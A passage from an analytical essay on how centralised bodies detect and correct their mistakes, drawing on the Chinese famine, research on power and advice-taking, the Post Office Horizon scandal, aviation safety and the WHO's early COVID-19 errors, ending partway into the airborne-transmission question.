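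The paper attributes this to how the state collected grain. Planners took a larger share from regions that they expected to produce more, and did not adjust the amounts to the actual harvest. Suppose two regions of equal population each need 200 kg of grain per person. Planners expect harvests of 400 kg per person in one and 250 kg in the other, so they set quotas of 200 kg and 50 kg, which would leave everybody with exactly enough. Then both harvests fall 20% short, to 320 kg and 200 kg. If officials still collect the full quotas, people in the more productive region are left with 120 kg each and those in the less productive one with 150 kg. Both regions go hungry, although together they have grown 30% more than they need. If planners had learned of the shortfall in time, they could have cut the quotas to 120 kg and zero. Nobody in either region would have starved, although the cities would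 have received less than half the grain they were expecting.

This explanation needs only a centre that cannot collect new information and act on it fast enough, even if nobody lies. Fear of punishment made the problem worse. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter criticising the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of forced industrialisation and collective farming that led to the famine. Mao dismissed Peng and began a purge of "rightist" officials, after which local officials took a serious risk if they reported a poor harvest. The famine had other causes too. The campaign moved workers from farms into industry, and the state fed the cities first and kept exporting grain.

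The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a reasonably free press, because journalists report hunger early and governments fear the voters. But *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), by Jean Drèze and Sen, estimated that ordinary malnutrition and poor health care caused so many more deaths in India than in China that the difference exceeded the Chinese famine's death toll every eight years or so. A free press is good at reporting sudden disasters but does much less about problems that stay much the same from year to year.

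### Do powerful people ignore advice?

Even when honest advice reaches people in power, they may not use it. Psychologists usually test this by asking participants to estimate something, showing them another person's estimate and letting them revise their own. The weight a participant gives the advice is the change in their estimate divided by the difference between the two original estimates. Someone who guesses 100, sees 200 and settles on 120 has given the advice a weight of 0.2.

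*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports a first study of 208 people who were about to enter business school. Co-workers rated how much each person took other people's opinions into account, and those who reported having more power at work got slightly lower ratings. The raw correlation was −0.09, which could easily be chance, and the relationship became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other things, such as whether the co-workers thought the person was a good leader.

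They then tried to create a feeling of power. In an online experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of coins in jars and then wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power, a time when they lacked it, or their recent meals. The people who wrote about having power gave advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who wrote about lacking it and 0.26 for those who wrote about meals. They were also more confident in their first guesses, which were no more accurate.

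In a further experiment, 126 students estimated university tuition fees. Those who remembered having power gave their adviser's estimate an average weight of 0.19, and the others gave it 0.25. A student who guessed $30,000 and had an adviser who said $40,000 would move to $31,900 with the first weight and $32,500 with the second. The students who remembered having power were wrong by $10,015 on average in their final estimates, and the others by $8,748. If power made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 9% of the time.

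*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reported much larger effects from almost the same writing exercise. Among 132 students, those who remembered having power gave advice a weight of 0.14, and those who remembered someone having power over them gave it 0.63. In another experiment, with 199 people, some participants were told that their adviser had been among the best 5% of earlier estimators. Among these participants, those who remembered having power ignored the expert completely in 56% of their judgements, compared with 7% for those who remembered lacking it.

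Tost and colleagues thought that powerful people see experts as rivals. They tested this on 202 adults, all of whom wrote about having power. Participants who expected to compete with their expert adviser in a later task ignored the expert's advice in 39% of judgements, compared with 15% for those who expected to cooperate. If they are right, an organisation could get its leaders to listen better by giving them a shared task with their advisers.

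The size of these effects is hard to believe. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way towards advisers described as poor, 37% towards those with a neutral description and 48% towards those described as good. The difference between a poor adviser and a good one was 16 percentage points, compared with the 49-point difference made by a few sentences about an old memory in the experiment with 132 students.

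The larger effects should carry little weight until other researchers have reproduced them. Many Co-Authors, a project in which Francesca Gino's collaborators state where the data in their joint papers came from, lists her as involved in collecting the data for all four of these experiments. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after allegations of research fraud (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). She denies any misconduct (Byrne, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, 2025), and Many Co-Authors makes no judgement about whether anyone falsified the data. The same caution applies to *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick), which reported that leaders who feel powerful talk more, and that their teams then communicate less and perform worse.

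Replications of related experiments give further grounds for doubt. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that remembering a time of power made people worse at taking another person's point of view. Many Labs 3, a multi-laboratory replication project, did not reproduce this, according to the entry *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* in FORRT's database of replications. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) reported an overall odds ratio of 0.85, where 1 means no effect, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33. Defenders of the writing exercise reply that it works only on people who can easily remember having had power.

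A brief feeling of power probably makes people slightly less willing to take advice, though it may have no effect. The experiments cannot show the effect of twenty years in office, which could be much worse. But an argument about powerful institutions should not depend on this mechanism.

### Nowhere else to go

A leader who dislikes criticism may still listen if ignoring it would have serious consequences for them. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) describes two ways that managers find out their organisation is failing. Some customers leave, and the managers see revenue fall but do not learn what is wrong. Others complain, which is more informative but takes effort that most people will not make unless they expect it to work. Managers are more likely to take a complaint seriously when the person making it could leave.

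A monopoly's customers cannot leave, so its managers don't get the warning that losing customers would give them. But Hirschman had seen in Nigeria that a little competition can make matters worse. The state railway was inefficient, although lorries competed with it even for peanuts grown 800 miles from the ports. The government covered the railway's losses, so its managers had little to fear when customers left. The customers who switched to lorries were the ones who would have complained most loudly. Hirschman thought the managers of such a "lazy monopoly" might welcome limited competition, because it gets rid of the most troublesome customers and keeps those too poor or too remote to go elsewhere. Similarly, when the most demanding parents move their children to private schools, the head of a bad state school has fewer critics.

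Closing off the alternatives does not always weaken criticism. If the big peanut traders cannot stop using the railway, they may force the government to improve it. This works only if complaining is safe and somebody has to respond. After East Germany closed its border in 1961, its citizens could neither leave nor complain. Hirschman described in a 1993 article how leaving and complaining strengthened each other in 1989, when thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary and others who stayed began to demonstrate in Leipzig.

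Complaints may achieve nothing if the people in charge do not suffer from their own mistakes. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, in *The Nerves of Government* (1963), described power as the ability to talk instead of listen, and as "the ability to afford not to learn". A city's only water company can misjudge what its customers want for decades because they have to keep paying, whereas a café that did the same might close within a year. Power in this sense delays the consequences of a mistake, which can grow in the meantime.

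Powerful organisations can also use their freedom from pressure to learn more. AT&T, which had a near-monopoly on American telephone service, spent some of its secure income on Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor in 1947. Under Deutsch's definition, powerful people are able to avoid learning. Some choose to learn anyway, but it is a problem that everyone else has to rely on that choice.

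The WHO cannot compel governments to follow its advice, so a government that thinks the advice is wrong can ignore it immediately without asking permission. This is hard in practice because no other organisation has the same standing. A minister who departs from the WHO's advice and turns out to be wrong will take the blame alone, whereas one who follows bad advice can share it.

### The cost of admitting a mistake

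Between 1999 and 2015 the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran its branches, for theft, fraud and false accounting. The evidence was shortfalls recorded by its accounting software, Horizon, but software faults had caused many of them. In July 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that its main expert witness, an engineer from the company that supplied Horizon, had failed to tell the courts about faults he knew of. The Post Office did not disclose this warning to the people it had convicted until 2020. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions the following year.

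The Post Office could have dropped its first few cases with little damage to itself. By 2013, admitting that Horizon made errors would have cast doubt on hundreds of convictions and on the accounts of more than 11,000 branches. As more people relied on the software, its faults became harder to admit, and the Post Office did more harm by not admitting them. A widely trusted adviser faces the same difficulty even if it prosecutes nobody, because it has to contradict advice that governments have already defended to their own citizens.

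The Post Office also chose the expert, and few defendants had the money or access to have their own specialist examine Horizon. Dictators have gone much further. In 1948 the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his views. Geneticists lost their posts, and for about sixteen years the officially recognised experts were people committed to his mistaken views. A body that can only advise may favour one side's experts in a milder way by choosing who sits on its committees, as aerosol scientists accused the WHO of doing during the pandemic.

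However, somebody has to choose the experts. A health agency that gave every self-described specialist an equal say would have to include people paid by tobacco companies. The safeguard is to let excluded experts publish, obtain the data and take their case to someone else.

Officials may also overestimate the harm they will suffer from admitting a mistake. From 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals told patients about medical errors and offered compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that the monthly rate of new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and the rate of lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole decline. But it did not bring the surge in lawsuits that hospital lawyers commonly feared.

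### Central bodies that correct themselves

Aviation is highly centralised, with one regulator in each country and a single set of international standards, and it has become extremely safe. Some of its methods came from a failure to pass on a warning. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after the crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

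The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots and controllers to report such incidents. Many of them did not trust a scheme run by the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, and it waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, unless they involved a crime or accident.

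The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, so its investigators do not work for the people whose rules may have contributed to a crash. Under international standards, the sole purpose of such investigations is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Like the WHO, the board has only advisory authority, but it usually judges other people's decisions, so it seldom has to admit a mistake of its own. It publishes its findings, and the regulator must reply to its recommendations in writing within 90 days.

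The system can still fail. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, FAA analysts estimated that the model could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed it. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China's regulator grounded the model the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March, after most other countries had acted. Passengers were safer because other regulators could ground the model without waiting for the FAA.

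Strict hierarchies can also make room for criticism from below. In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. They called these high-reliability organisations because they did dangerous work with few serious accidents. When work on a carrier becomes intense, decisions pass to whoever is nearest the problem and understands it best, whatever their rank, and even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can stop a landing. Landau and Donald Chisholm (1995) described a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the deck, where it could have wrecked a jet engine. The commander diverted the aircraft in the air to bases on land while the crew searched, and the next day praised the sailor at a formal ceremony.

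Researchers picked these organisations partly for their good records, so nobody knows how many others had similar habits and failed. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes false warnings and near-accidents in the American military's control of nuclear weapons, including some during the Cuban missile crisis, and shows that officers played them down to protect their units. The officers in charge of nuclear missiles could go for decades without finding out that a procedure was dangerous, whereas a flight-deck crew sees the result of a mistake within seconds and may die of it.

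Appeal courts concentrate authority even more, since a handful of judges can overturn the decisions of thousands. They work because the losing side has a strong motive to look for errors and can take them to judges who did not make the original decision. Those judges publish their reasons, and often their disagreements. Nobody can appeal against the decisions of the highest court, and its mistakes can last a long time. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the members of the US Supreme Court were "infallible only because we are final". The court upheld racial segregation in 1896, despite a dissent in which Justice John Marshall Harlan set out the case against it, and did not reject it for state schools until 1954. In Britain, the House of Lords ruled in 1898 that it could not depart from its own earlier decisions, and gave up this rule only in 1966.

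Each of these arrangements counters one way that power weakens criticism. Pilots and sailors can report their own mistakes without ruining their careers, so they have less reason to hide them. Accident investigators and appeal judges do not answer to the people whose decisions they examine, so they have little to lose by saying that an error was made. Published findings let outsiders see whether those in charge have responded. These arrangements can work without breaking up the central body, but someone outside it must be able to obtain its records. The sub-postmasters always had the right to appeal, but for years it did them little good because the Post Office and its supplier held the evidence. A judge ruled in December 2019 that faults in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls, but only after 555 sub-postmasters had pooled their claims in a civil case and obtained the supplier's log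 of known errors.

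## The WHO's early mistakes and how long each lasted

In 2020 the WHO had 194 member states, each with one vote in the World Health Assembly. The Assembly meets every year in Geneva, sets policy, approves the budget and elects the Director-General, who runs the organisation. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, a former Ethiopian health minister, has held the post since 2017. The WHO also has six regional offices. The governments in each region in effect choose its director, so the Director-General has limited control over the regions.

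Most of the WHO's influence comes from its technical advice. Its staff normally recruit a guideline group of outside experts, who review the evidence and try to agree on recommendations, while a standing committee checks their methods. In an emergency the staff can publish interim guidance with fewer steps.

Unlike the guidelines, the IHR bind states. A government must assess an unusual outbreak within 48 hours, and if the outbreak might be an international emergency, it must tell the WHO within another 24. The WHO can also ask a government to verify a report, as it asked China on 3 January 2020 about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. But it cannot send investigators into a country without the government's consent, or punish a government for hiding information.

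Under the IHR, the Director-General's strongest measure is to declare a PHEIC. The Director-General first takes advice from an emergency committee of outside experts, which also hears from the affected state. *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, whose review the Assembly had requested, calls a declaration the "loudest alarm" available. An outbreak is a candidate if it meets two of four conditions: it seriously affects health, is unusual or unexpected, could well spread internationally, or could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade. A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which governments are free to ignore.

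### Ten statements and decisions

The table lists ten things that the WHO said or did between January and June 2020 and that critics later held against it.

| Date in 2020 | What the WHO said or did | Evidence at the time | When it changed | Time to correction | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Tweeted that China had found "no clear evidence" of human-to-human transmission | The WHO's own technical lead thought limited transmission possible | 19 January ("limited" transmission), 21 January ("very clear") | 5 to 7 days | New information from China |
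| 23 January | Gave the global risk as "moderate" in a daily report | The WHO's own assessment was "high" | 26 January | 3 days | Its own staff |
| 23 January | Did not declare a PHEIC | Transmission between people in Wuhan, a few cases abroad | 30 January | 7 days | Transmission between people in other countries |
| 29 January | Advised that healthy people in the community did not need masks | Few direct studies; by 2 April, evidence of transmission before symptoms | 5 June, after a partial change on 6 April | 128 days | Outside scientists, governments that had already changed their advice, and a review the WHO had commissioned |
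| 30 January | Advised against travel restrictions | Mixed | Qualified on 29 February | Disputed whether it was a mistake | Continued spread |
| 17 March | Advised people with symptoms to avoid ibuprofen | A hypothesis and a French minister's warning | 18 March | 1 day | Enquiries to doctors treating patients |
| 28 March | Tweeted that COVID-19 was not airborne | Disputed by aerosol scientists | 9 July (possible), 30 April 2021 (more fully) | 3 to 13 months | Outside scientists |
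| 24 April | Published a brief stating that there was no evidence that antibodies protect people from a second infection | Most infected people were expected to gain some protection | 25 April | 1 day | Public criticism |
| 25 May | Announced a pause in testing hydroxychloroquine | A large study with unverified data | 3 June | 9 days | Its trial's safety committee, amid outside criticism of the study |
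| 8 June | Called transmission by people without symptoms "very rare" | A few small studies; models suggested much more | 9 June | 1 day | Public criticism |

### A warning and a tweet on the same day

WHO's *COVID-19* (2020), an outbreak notice of 12 January, reported no infections among health workers and no clear evidence that the virus passed between people. The WHO also said it was "reassured" by the quality of China's investigations.

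Two days later Maria Van Kerkhove, the American epidemiologist who led the WHO's technical work on the virus, told reporters in Geneva that there might have been limited transmission between people, mainly within families. She said this would not be surprising, given what scientists knew about related viruses, and that a wider outbreak was possible. Reuters reported the warning that day, and ASCP's *WHO Says New Coronavirus Identified In China Might Have Limited Potential* (2020) relayed it to American pathologists the next morning. But on the day of the briefing, the WHO also tweeted that preliminary Chinese investigations had found "no clear evidence" of human-to-human transmission.

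Business Insider, citing a report by Julian Borger of the *Guardian*, attributed the tweet to unease inside the WHO that Van Kerkhove's briefing conflicted with the Chinese findings. If so, a WHO official had publicly reported the danger, and a colleague then weakened the message for the sake of balance.

The tweet accurately described what Chinese investigators had told the WHO, but it was misleading because readers could easily take "no clear evidence" from 41 cases as evidence that the virus did not spread between people. The Independent Panel found that by the end of December there were already signs that it probably did. In one family, a woman who had visited the Wuhan seafood market fell ill, and scans of her husband and son, who had not been there, showed similar lung damage.

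The WHO may not have known all of this at the time. It asked China for information on 1 and 2 January, but its first mission did not reach Wuhan until 20 January. In recordings from that month, which the Associated Press obtained in 2020, WHO officials complained privately that China was giving them information only minutes before it appeared on state television. The WHO was relying on the government with the most to lose from bad news, and had no independent way to check what that government told it.

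The WHO corrected its position in steps. On 19 January its Western Pacific regional office tweeted that there was evidence of limited transmission between people. The next day, Chinese experts confirmed on national television that the virus was spreading between people and had infected health workers. On 21 January the regional office said this transmission was "now very clear", and a WHO spokesman in Geneva told reporters the same, according to the United Nations Office at Geneva (UNOG).

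The WHO was slower to acknowledge the tweet. In April, the WHO (2020) published its first account of its response, a timeline that included Van Kerkhove's warning but left out the tweet. The longer timeline that replaced it (WHO 2020) includes both.

### The week before the emergency

Tedros convened an emergency committee of 15 experts on 22 January. They could not agree, met again the next day, and split evenly. By then they knew that the virus was spreading between people, that it had spread further within one health care facility, and that a quarter of confirmed cases were severe. They also had an early estimate that each infected person would infect between 1.4 and 2.5 others. According to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020), several members still thought it was too early to declare an emergency, partly because the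 only choice was between a full emergency and none.

Tedros accepted the committee's advice, but he did not have to. In July 2022 he declared mpox a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) although most of the committee advising him was opposed. In late January 2020 he flew to Beijing, met President Xi Jinping on 28 January and reconvened the committee two days later. By then there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China, and the virus had spread between people in four of them. The committee now recommended a PHEIC, and Tedros declared one the same day.

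The Independent Panel concluded that the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January, which makes the declaration on 30 January about eight days late. China had reported 830 cases when Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January, and by 30 January the WHO had counted 7,818 worldwide. Some of the increase came from wider testing, and nobody knows how much governments would have done with an extra week.

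When the experts were evenly divided, the WHO in practice treated the tie as a no. Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy applies the same rule to disputed proposals, and it makes sense when a wrong yes does more harm than a wrong no. For a fast-spreading virus, a wrong no is probably worse. But false alarms also do harm, because governments that feel misled once may ignore the next alarm. Critics had accused the WHO of exaggerating the 2009 influenza pandemic, which turned out milder than many had feared.

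### Were travel restrictions bad advice?

When Tedros declared the emergency, the committee recommended no restrictions on travel, based on the information it had. The IHR aim partly to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade. Governments that expect others to close their borders have a reason to hide outbreaks, and people find ways around closures. Restrictions may also only delay an epidemic. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues (2020), in a modelling study in *Science*, estimated that the Wuhan travel ban delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days, but cut cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. They also estimated that stopping 90% of travel to and from China would do little in the long run unless countries also halved transmission at home.

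However, a delay helps a government that uses it to prepare, and some islands that closed their borders early kept the virus out for long periods. On 29 February the WHO acknowledged that restrictions might be justified at the start of an outbreak if they were brief and gave countries time to prepare. The panel's *Second report on progress* (2021) included travel limits among the measures that work.

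The WHO's advice against travel restrictions was too general for countries as different as New Zealand and Belgium, but the evidence does not show that it was simply wrong. Governments could also disregard it, and Australia and the United States restricted arrivals from China within days. A central body with the power to keep borders open would have prevented any damage from these restrictions, but it would also have prevented other countries from learning from them.

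### 128 days on masks

On 29 January the WHO advised that people without symptoms did not need to wear masks in the community, because there was no evidence that masks protected them. On 5 June it advised governments to encourage the public to wear masks where the virus was spreading widely and people could not keep their distance, such as on buses and in shops.

This advice was defensible for the first weeks. Few studies had tested masks outside hospitals, and health workers were running short of them. In early February Tedros warned of four-to-six-month delays in supplies of masks and protective suits. But the advice also assumed that people who felt well were unlikely to infect others, and on 2 April the WHO reported that people could transmit the virus before they had symptoms. After that, telling only sick people to cover their mouths made much less sense. The shortage was also a weaker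 reason to discourage masks that people could sew at home.

Other authorities backed public mask-wearing before the WHO did. The Czech government required face coverings in public in March, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended cloth ones on 3 April. Three days later the WHO issued new guidance that left the decision to governments, while warning that masks might give people a false sense of security and divert supplies from health workers. The June advice drew on a WHO-commissioned review of earlier studies.

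Counting from 2 April, the mistake lasted 64 days, half as long as the table gives. Its importance is also easy to exaggerate. In a randomised trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages, Jason Abaluck and colleagues (2022) found that promoting masks raised the share of people wearing them properly from 13% to 42% and reduced symptomatic infections by about 9%. Across billions of people that would be a large benefit, but masks alone would not have stopped the pandemic.

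### Corrections within a day or two

On 14 March the French health minister, Olivier Véran, warned that ibuprofen might make COVID-19 worse. Three days later a WHO spokesman recommended that people with symptoms take paracetamol instead while WHO experts looked into it. On 18 March the WHO said it did not recommend against ibuprofen. It had asked doctors treating patients and heard of no harm beyond the drug's usual side effects.

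In its brief on immunity, the WHO sensibly warned governments considering "immunity passports" for recovered people that antibody tests could not yet guarantee that somebody was safe. But it also said there was "no evidence" that people with antibodies were protected from a second infection, which journalists and readers took to mean that recovering from the disease might give no immunity. The next day, the WHO explained that it expected most infected people to gain some protection.

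The tweet of 14 January had caused similar confusion. Scientists often say "no evidence" when nobody has studied the question, but most other people take it to mean that the answer is no. In January the phrase made the virus seem less dangerous, and in April it made the outlook for recovered patients seem worse.

On 8 June Van Kerkhove told reporters that people without symptoms seemed to infect others only very rarely. The World Economic Forum's *COVID-19 hits new milestone while 'worsening' globally* (2020) took her to mean that such people were probably not a main driver of new infections. Epidemiologists objected at once. She had been referring to people who never develop symptoms, but few listeners would have distinguished them from people who infect others a day or two before they start to cough. The next day she explained that she had been answering a question based on a handful of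 small studies, not stating WHO policy. She added that in some models around 40% of transmission came from people without symptoms.

The risk rating was the most mundane of these errors. In its daily reports for 23, 24 and 25 January, the WHO gave the global risk as "moderate", although it had assessed the risk as high. It corrected this in a footnote to the next report, and Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare's *Timeline COVID-19* lists the change as an admission of error. Few people read footnotes in situation reports, so some who had relied on the lower rating probably never heard about the change.

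### Hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine is an old malaria drug that doctors also prescribe for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. In March 2020 a small French study reported that it reduced the amount of virus in COVID-19 patients, and President Donald Trump began calling it a "game changer". *COVID-19 therapeutics* (Singh and Ravinetto, 2020) describes the confusion that followed. Italy offered the drug to all COVID-19 patients at public expense, the American drug regulator authorised it for some hospital patients, and the British regulator wanted doctors to use it only in trials.

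On 18 March the WHO and its partners launched the Solidarity trial, which randomly assigned hospital patients to one of four treatments or to standard care. By late May more than 400 hospitals in 35 countries were recruiting, and nearly 3,500 patients had enrolled.

On 22 May *The Lancet* published a study of 96,032 hospital patients on six continents. Those who had received hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine were about 30% more likely to die than similar patients who had not, and they developed dangerous heart rhythms more often. Doctors had chosen which patients to treat, so the result could have arisen because they gave the drugs to sicker people. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the paper's four authors.

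The group in charge of Solidarity paused the hydroxychloroquine part of the trial on 23 May, and Tedros announced the pause two days later. A question-and-answer sheet posted by NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, said the group had made no judgement about whether the drug was harmful. The trial's safety committee was to review the evidence by mid-June.

Britain's RECOVERY trial, which was also testing the drug, kept going after the same news. The British regulator raised its concerns with the trial's leaders on 22 May, and by 24 May an independent committee with access to the trial's confidential results had checked the deaths so far and found no reason to stop. The WHO expected a similar check to take about three weeks for its Solidarity trial, whose data came from many more countries.

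*Open letter to MR Mehra, SS Desai, F Ruschitzka, and AN Patel* (2020), published on 28 May by the statistician James Watson and his co-signatories, listed ten concerns about the *Lancet* paper. Surgisphere's hospitals in Africa supposedly accounted for a quarter of the continent's COVID-19 cases and 40% of its deaths, and supposedly had advanced electronic monitoring of patients' hearts. The paper's data included more deaths from five Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded. Patients on different continents were implausibly alike. The average dose was 100 mg a day above the American regulator's recommendation, although two-thirds of the data came from North America. Mehra and his colleagues had refused to name the hospitals or share the data.

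Many of the critics had good reason to examine the *Lancet* paper closely. Watson and several other signatories worked at a research unit in Bangkok that was running its own trial of the drug, which the paper had interrupted. The critics did not need the WHO's permission to write, and the WHO could not have stopped them.

On 29 May *The Lancet* published a correction that moved one hospital from Australia to Asia, which cut the number of Australian patients from 609 to 63. It said the findings had not changed. Watson told The BMJ (*Covid-19*, 2020) that the correction addressed only one of the ten points. By then the letter had 146 signatories. On 2 June *The Lancet* published a formal expression of concern.

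Tedros announced on 3 June that the trial would resume, citing the safety committee's recommendation (transcript in Rev, 2020). The committee had reviewed the deaths about two weeks ahead of schedule and found no reason to change the trial. Three of the four *Lancet* authors retracted the paper on 4 June because Surgisphere would not give independent auditors the full data. The journal's notice is dated 5 June, two weeks after the paper was published.

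Hydroxychloroquine did not work, but it took a proper trial to establish this. On 5 June RECOVERY's investigators reported that 25.7% of patients given the drug had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of those given usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. They stopped testing it, and the WHO did the same on 17 June.

A short pause to check whether a drug is killing people is a reasonable precaution, and the WHO reversed it as soon as its own data allowed. The decision had worse effects outside the WHO's trial. France, Italy and Australia also stopped enrolling patients or withdrew permission to use the drug in the days after the paper appeared. Buddha Basnyat, one of the signatories, expected the episode to damage trials around the world, especially in poorer countries, and the WHO could not restore patients' confidence in those trials simply by restarting its own. Singh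 and Ravinetto argue that because regulators elsewhere follow the WHO, its trial committees should have a study's data verified before acting on it, however prestigious the journal.

### The lost month

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly asked Tedros to commission an independent review of the pandemic response. He chose Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, to lead it. The WHO's own evaluation department had staffed earlier reviews, but this panel had a separate secretariat that answered to its members. The panel was not fully independent, because one member, the Chinese physician Zhong Nanshan, had announced on television on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

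In its main report, published in May 2021, the Independent Panel credited the WHO with passing on the first alert quickly, but criticised it for describing the risk according to the balance of existing evidence, its usual practice under the IHR. The panel argued that, with a new respiratory virus, the WHO could have told governments to assume human-to-human transmission until evidence showed otherwise. It blamed much of this caution on the IHR themselves, which it thought were better suited to preventing hasty action than to prompting fast action. The panel acknowledged that it was judging with hindsight.

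Its harshest finding concerned February 2020, which it called a "lost month". On 30 January the emergency committee had said that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found and isolated cases early, traced contacts and promoted social distancing. On 4 February, when only 176 cases were known outside China, Tedros spoke of a "window of opportunity". Yet only a minority of countries organised a comprehensive response. Most waited until March, when the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic (a word with no legal meaning in the IHR), or until their hospitals were filling up.

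The panel gave two explanations. Governments did not understand how serious the threat was or what to do about it, and waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the danger was uncertain. The WHO probably contributed to both by sounding measured in January. But by 30 January governments had been told of 170 deaths in China and of cases in 18 other countries, and the WHO did not prevent them from preparing.

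Many governments misread the danger in the same way. At first they tested only people who had symptoms and had recently been to Wuhan, so most of the cases they found had links to China, and the virus did not appear to be spreading locally. Dozens of governments could have tested more widely, but they used the same narrow rule, so there were far fewer independent checks than governments.

The panel also compared 28 countries, chosen to include some of the best, worst and middling results. Most of those that contained the virus aggressively, such as South Korea, New Zealand and Vietnam, coordinated their response centrally. The panel thought that high-level coordinating bodies were critical to adapting when information changed. The worst performers had uncoordinated responses and leaders who dismissed scientific evidence. The comparison cannot separate the effect of central coordination from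 that of other advantages, such as recent experience of SARS or being an island, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that centralised bodies always adapt more slowly.

### Why some mistakes lasted days and others months

Excluding the disputed travel advice, the WHO changed its position on seven of the nine remaining items within nine days. The other two, on masks and airborne transmission, took more than a hundred days. The WHO had the same Director-General, legal powers and member states throughout, so centralisation alone cannot explain the difference. Centralisation could still have slowed every correction a little, but a comparison within one institution would not show this.

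The quick corrections usually brought a careless public statement into line with what the WHO's own experts believed. Staff had rated the global risk as high and only had to fix a line in a report. The WHO had recorded presymptomatic transmission two months before Van Kerkhove's remark, and the specialists who wrote about antibodies already expected them to give some protection. The slower corrections, on masks and airborne transmission, required the experts responsible for the guidance to change their minds.

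How long a mistake lasted also depended on how easily someone could settle the question. Solidarity had a safety committee that already had the data and the authority to recommend a restart. On 21 January WHO officials could point to infected health workers. No comparable fact could settle the question of masks in April, because the two sides disagreed about what to do when evidence was weak. The WHO wanted better studies before it advised billions of people to cover their faces, while its critics thought that a cheap and probably harmless precaution did not need better studies.

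The last difference is how much people had come to rely on the advice. Almost nobody had changed their plans because of the ibuprofen statement by the following evening. By June, governments had spent months telling their citizens that healthy people did not need masks, and hospitals had planned their supplies on the same basis. As with the Post Office's software, a correction became more embarrassing with every month that people relied on the mistake. A quick correction prevents that reliance from building up, so the greater reliance in the slow cases may have been partly a result of the delay as well as a cause of it.

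## Why the WHO was slow to accept airborne transmission

The WHO took longer to correct its denial that COVID-19 was airborne than to correct any of its other early mistakes. It issued the denial on 28 March 2020, and specialists wrote to Tedros to dispute it four days later. The WHO did not publish a web page clearly accepting that the virus spreads through the air until 23 December 2021, almost 21 months after the denial.

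### Droplets and aerosols

When people breathe, talk or cough, they release wet particles of many sizes. Doctors have traditionally called particles larger than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) droplets and smaller ones aerosols. They assumed that droplets fall to the ground within a metre or two. Airborne transmission means catching a disease by inhaling particles that stay suspended in the air.

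The two routes call for different precautions. If a virus spreads mainly through droplets, people can avoid it by keeping their distance, washing their hands and cleaning surfaces. If it spreads mainly through aerosols, people can catch it from across a stuffy room or in a room an infected person has just left, so they need to open windows, filter the air, meet outdoors and wear respirators, which are close-fitting masks such as the N95 that filter out fine particles.

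In still air, a particle's falling speed is roughly proportional to the square of its diameter. A particle 5 micrometres across takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres, one of 20 micrometres takes about two minutes, and one of 100 micrometres takes five or six seconds. The change is gradual, with no threshold at 5 micrometres. Particles also shrink as they dry, and exhaled breath can carry even fairly large ones for metres. *How did we get here* (Randall, Ewing and colleagues, 2021) traced the history of the 5-micrometre boundary and concluded that it does not match the physics.

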